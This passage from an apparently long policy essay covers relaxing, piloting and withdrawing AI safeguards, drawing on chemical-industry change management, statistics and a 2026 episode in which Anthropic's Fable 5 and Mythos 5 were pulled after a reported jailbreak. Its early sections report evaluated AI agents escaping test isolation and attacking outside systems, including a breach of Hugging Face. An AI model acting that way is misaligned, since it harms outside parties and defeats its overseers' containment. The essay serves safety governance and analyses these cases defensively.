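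These practices take time, so some testing may not happen. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work while they made repairs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get to test a newer Claude model before its release. If evaluators lose access to unfiltered models for long, developers will have to set their safeguards with less independent evidence of what the models can do.

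### Operational failure or unreliable conduct

Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers split into two camps, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026). One blamed poor security, which better containment and monitoring could fix. The other blamed the models' alignment and doubted that barriers would hold for long. Both explanations fit into one calculation:

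expected break-ins = runs × share with a route outside × share of those in which the model attacks outsiders × share that monitoring fails to stop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators make 100,000 runs without monitoring, 0.5% of the runs have an accidental internet connection, and the model attacks outsiders in 20% of those. The evaluators should expect 100 break-ins. Checking the isolation well enough to cut accidental connections to 0.05% would reduce that to 10, as would using a model that attacks in only 2% of connected runs. Doing both would reduce it to one.

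The operational reading fits Anthropic's incidents best, because the prompts were misleading and the incidents would not have happened in sealed environments. It fits AISI's incident worst, because AISI opened the connection on purpose. Some of AISI's tasks had faulty instructions, but Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where the instructions were sound. In OpenAI's case, the models created their own route out, so the second factor in the calculation depended on the third. Better barriers will help less as models get better at breaking them, unless the models also become less inclined to try.

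Across models, the share of runs that ended in an attempted attack ranged from zero to 60%, even though the simulated challenges and opportunities were the same. This variation is the strongest evidence that the models' conduct mattered, because they should have behaved much more alike if the setup alone had been to blame.

The tests did fail operationally, partly because evaluators relied on the models' restraint without measuring it. That restraint did provide some protection. Agents stayed within bounds in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in the attack on Hugging Face. But restraint failed in a fifth of one model's runs, so it can't be the only safeguard between that model and the public. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

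Anthropic thinks this conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But approved penetration testers do tell it to, and Anthropic has supplied Mythos 5 to selected partners without its cyber safeguards. These testers can't isolate the model because they work on real systems, but they can restrict its connections to addresses the client has authorized and have a monitor end the session if the model tries to reach anything else. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing guidance for these partners.

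## Rolling out a relaxation and withdrawing it

Even after careful testing, some of the estimates behind a relaxation will be wrong. How a developer introduces the change affects how much harm a wrong estimate can do before someone corrects it. Chemical plants handle this with a procedure called management of change, most of which also works for AI safeguards.

### Writing the change down

US employers that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must have written procedures for changing their chemicals, technology, equipment or methods. The rule, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists five matters that employers must address before any change. The table applies them to a hypothetical pilot in which a developer turns off its hacking filter for 500 accounts at security firms.

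| What the rule requires | Entry for the pilot |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The filter blocks a third of the firms' authorized work, and tests suggest that stronger logins and monitoring can replace it |
| Effect on safety and health | Expected harm before and after, with stolen accounts as the main risk |
| Changes to operating procedures | Reviewers read flagged conversations from these accounts within an hour |
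| Time period | Six months, ending on a stated date |
| Authorization | The head of safeguards, who does not report to the product team |

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. A new version of a model isn't a replacement in kind, even if its name and filters stay the same, because it may be better at hacking or refuse less often. The developer should therefore review its relaxations again with each new version.

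OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, suggests a checklist and one authorized reviewer for minor, well-understood changes, and a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments for complex ones. A developer could likewise use a checklist to add another hospital on terms it has already tested, and keep the full review for lifting a filter for the first time.

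Someone outside the product team should approve the change because that team hears the complaints and benefits from the sales. But a safety reviewer who never hears from blocked users may refuse too many changes, so the record should also include what those users would lose if the change is refused.

Eslamimehr's proposed SAGE design includes an AI counterpart to this record, a digitally signed "release manifest" that ties together the test results, unresolved findings, access controls, monitoring, rollback plan, approval and expiry date. Software can read the manifest, so it could restore the filter on the expiry date if nobody has renewed the approval.

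Unplanned changes need the same treatment. CSB's *Management of Change* (2001), a bulletin from the US board that investigates chemical accidents, recommends applying management of change to departures from normal operation as well as to planned changes. CSB believes a proper review could have helped prevent or limit the two 1998 accidents the bulletin discusses. That conclusion rests on the investigators' judgment rather than a comparison of plants with and without the procedure, but the events at OpenAI in July fit it well. A formal review before staff rebuilt the package service might have brought in the team that had noticed agents misusing it in May.

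### What a pilot can reveal

Suppose serious misuse occurs once per 10,000 account-months, where one account-month is one account in use for one month. The pilot covers 500 accounts for six months, or 3,000 account-months.

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

The pilot will therefore show no serious misuse about three times out of four. If the developer then extends the relaxation to 50,000 accounts, it should expect 60 cases a year.

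| Pilot | Account-months | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 500 accounts for six months | 3,000 | 26% |
| 500 accounts for two years | 12,000 | 70% |
| 5,000 accounts for six months | 30,000 | 95% |

Six months without a case should barely change the developer's estimate of the rate. If the developer initially thought that rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 were equally likely, it should now put the chance of the lower rate at about 57%.

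These figures also assume that the developer notices every case. If it notices only half, the chance that it notices one during the first pilot falls to 14%.

The pilot is still worth running, partly because it limits the damage. The developer should expect 0.3 serious cases in six months with 500 accounts, compared with 30 if it had started with all 50,000. The developer also learns about common problems, such as reviewers who can't keep up or users who lose their security keys, and about how much work the relaxation makes possible.

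### What to count instead

Since serious misuse is too rare to measure in a small pilot, the developer should count more frequent events that tend to precede it. These include near misses, such as when a thief logs in but a reviewer stops them before the model answers. The US chemical rule requires employers to investigate any incident that "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release, starting within 48 hours, and to review the report with the staff whose work it affects. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to investigate its agents' use of the internet in May and tell the people who handled the July outage what it had found.

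Odd account behavior, such as a login from an unfamiliar device followed by a burst of requests, is another useful sign. If such signs normally appear once in 200 account-months, the developer should expect 15 during the pilot. A rise to 30 would be unlikely to be due to chance. Similar accounts that still have the filter make a good comparison, because their figures would also rise if thieves had become more active everywhere.

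The developer has to choose signs of misuse that legitimate use of the relaxation won't produce. Once penetration testers can write exploits, a count of suspicious conversations will rise even if nobody misuses anything, because the testers' conversations will contain many more exploits. Logins from unfamiliar devices won't rise for that reason. But a patient account thief may produce no sign at all, so a normal count doesn't show that serious misuse is rare.

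Planted test requests help with that weakness. Testers imitate a thief on some of the pilot accounts without warning the reviewers, and the developer records how many of these tests the reviewers catch and how quickly. If they catch only half, the developer knows that an absence of reported cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Checking every week

An ordinary significance test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm when run at five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, and about a 25% chance when run at 20. Testing only at the end of the pilot avoids this, but it would leave a dangerous relaxation in place for months.

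Anytime-valid statistics, such as the betting test that Zhou and colleagues use for audits, avoid both problems. In a simple version for counting warning signs, the developer again starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the relaxation has doubled the rate:

stake = 2^(signs seen) × e^(−signs expected)

As in the audits, the developer stops the pilot if the stake reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The developer should expect five signs in the first two months. If it sees 10, the stake is about 7 and the pilot continues, but 12 would bring the stake to about 28 and the pilot would stop. If the rate has doubled, the stake takes roughly three months to reach 20.

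The developer can also use the stake to decide when to expand. If the rate has doubled, the chance that the stake ever falls to 1/20 is also at most 5%. If the developer expected ten signs after four months and has seen ten, the stake is about 0.047, just below 1/20, which is good evidence that the rate has not doubled. The developer can keep using the formula as it adds accounts, provided it updates the expected number of signs.

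This works only if the signs are independent of one another. One thief may trigger ten alerts in an evening, so the developer should count affected accounts instead of alerts. The developer also needs a reliable estimate of the normal rate, which it can get from the months before the pilot.

### Stop signs and rehearsals

A developer that decides what counts as a bad result only after seeing one will find reasons to continue. It should therefore write down the stop signs before the pilot begins. For the 500 accounts, these could be:

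- one confirmed case of serious misuse
- a stake of 20
- an approved account for sale
- a planted attack that reviewers miss for more than a day
- monitoring that stops working for more than an hour

The first needs no statistics, because one case in 3,000 account-months is already more than the developer expected.

Anthropic plans to use its jailbreak severity scale in this way. For jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

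Someone on duty at night must have the authority to withdraw the relaxation if there are signs that it should stop, and must know that the switch for restoring the filter works. The developer can test the switch by restoring the filter for a few pilot accounts without warning and timing how long it takes. The test also shows which work stops when the filter returns, and so how much users gain from the relaxation. It may reveal that the old filter no longer runs properly with the current model, or that the only available switch cuts off every customer.

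### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two whole models within hours. The table combines Anthropic's statements with Axios' account in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
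| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

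The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign national could use either model. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

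Users lost access about four and a half hours after the directive arrived. That is quick for a product with so many users, but a thief would have had plenty of time to get one piece of attack code.

### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It says the flaws Anthropic saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new leading model.

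Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

Officials objected mainly to how Anthropic had reacted. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and overconfidence. Nolan also cited a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but nobody has published evidence for this.

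The evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic later found in tests that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the bypass would probably score zero for capability gain on the company's severity scale. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

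The officials had a better point about procedure. On the morning of 12 June, nobody could rule out that the same technique would also produce something worse. Anthropic had told the public for months that Mythos-class models were dangerous without strong safeguards, so it could hardly expect officials to ignore a report that someone had bypassed those safeguards. An intermediate step, prepared in advance, might have satisfied both sides. For example, Anthropic could have sent all requests to look for flaws in code to its older model for a few days while it tested the technique on harder tasks.

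The government had no agreed procedure either. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the office responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed it, because letters of this type don't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Because the company and the government had not agreed in advance on which signs would justify a stop, each had to judge the other's motives as well as the bypass.

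### The staged return

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed use only by the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he could change the list "at any time". Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger depends mostly on who has access, since the government could check a list of organizations but not the general public.

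Fable 5 needed a technical change, so Anthropic trained a filter against the technique in Amazon's report. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the export controls ended. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the fix as a single filter that ended an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 then returned to Anthropic's apps and developer platform, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Many of Anthropic's international Mythos partners were also still waiting.

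Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. These promises should make a similar surprise less likely.

### What the withdrawal cost and could not recall

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most users could fall back on Opus 4.8 and lost only what Fable 5 did better. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost more, because any serious flaw they would have found in those two weeks stayed open for longer. Nobody has published an estimate of how much was lost overall.

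Some of the damage continued after the models returned. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that other countries can shut off infrastructure they control. A hospital that fears another shutdown may choose a weaker open-weight model it can run itself, and open-weight models come with fewer safeguards.

Fable 5 had been public for more than three days when it went offline. Anthropic could stop new answers, but it could not take back any exploit code or lists of flaws that users had saved, and people who had learned the bypass still knew it. Beyond that, it could only search its stored conversations for other uses of the technique. With a 30-day retention limit, conversations from 9 June would expire on 9 July, so a developer that withdraws a model should pause deletion until it finishes the search.

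Withdrawing a relaxation is normally far less disruptive than this, because users keep the model and lose only the extra permissions. That is a good reason to build switches for individual filters and groups of accounts before anyone needs them.

### Why relaxations persist

OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone monitors a time limit. Temporary relaxations of AI safeguards can easily become permanent too. Customers build their work around a relaxation and complain if it ends, while the people it endangers usually don't know it exists. The employee who remembers why it was temporary may also leave. A developer that grants 20 temporary exemptions a year and forgets to end one in ten will have ten forgotten exemptions after five years.

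AISI's policy of allowing internet access in its tests is an example of a relaxation that outlived its justification as models improved.

Commercial pressure makes withdrawal harder. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that when the June directive arrived, Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Any company in that position has a strong reason to keep its best product available, though these facts do not show that money influenced Anthropic's response to the bypass.

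Companies have also loosened their general commitments. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause and waived its data retention rule for some customers. It justified the first change partly by pointing to less careful competitors. That argument may be sound, but any competitor can use it too, so it doesn't establish where the loosening should stop.

Organizational changes can also weaken a safeguard without anyone deciding to relax it. After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to require a formal review of reorganizations, staff changes and budget cuts that could affect safety. In 2013 the board rated OSHA's response unacceptable, and OSHA's current rule still doesn't mention such changes. An AI developer that halves its team of reviewers has relaxed its monitoring for every customer, and should record and review that decision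 as it would any other relaxation.

### Restrictions persist too

Restrictions can also remain after the reasons for them are gone. Employees may hesitate to lift a filter because they could be blamed for the next attack, while nobody is blamed for a drug that arrives a year late. For example, it may have been reasonable to accept extra false positives from the filter that ended the June standoff in order to get Fable 5 back, but that reason disappeared once the controls had ended.

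A restriction can also lose its purpose because other tools improve. For example, a filter that blocked only the discovery of the Log4Shell flaw would now slow users down without protecting anyone.

Both relaxations and restrictions should have an expiry date and a named person who must justify renewing them. The expiry should be a fixed calendar date, because an exemption that lasts until a product is ready, like Anthropic's for zero data retention on Mythos 5.2, lasts longer if the product is late.

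Whether an exemption or a filter ends when nobody renews it should depend on the harm that could follow. An exemption from a filter on dangerous pathogens should end by default, because a forgotten one could contribute to deaths. If a filter blocks basic programming help, the filter itself should end by default, because removing it is unlikely to do much harm and the developer can restore it the same day.
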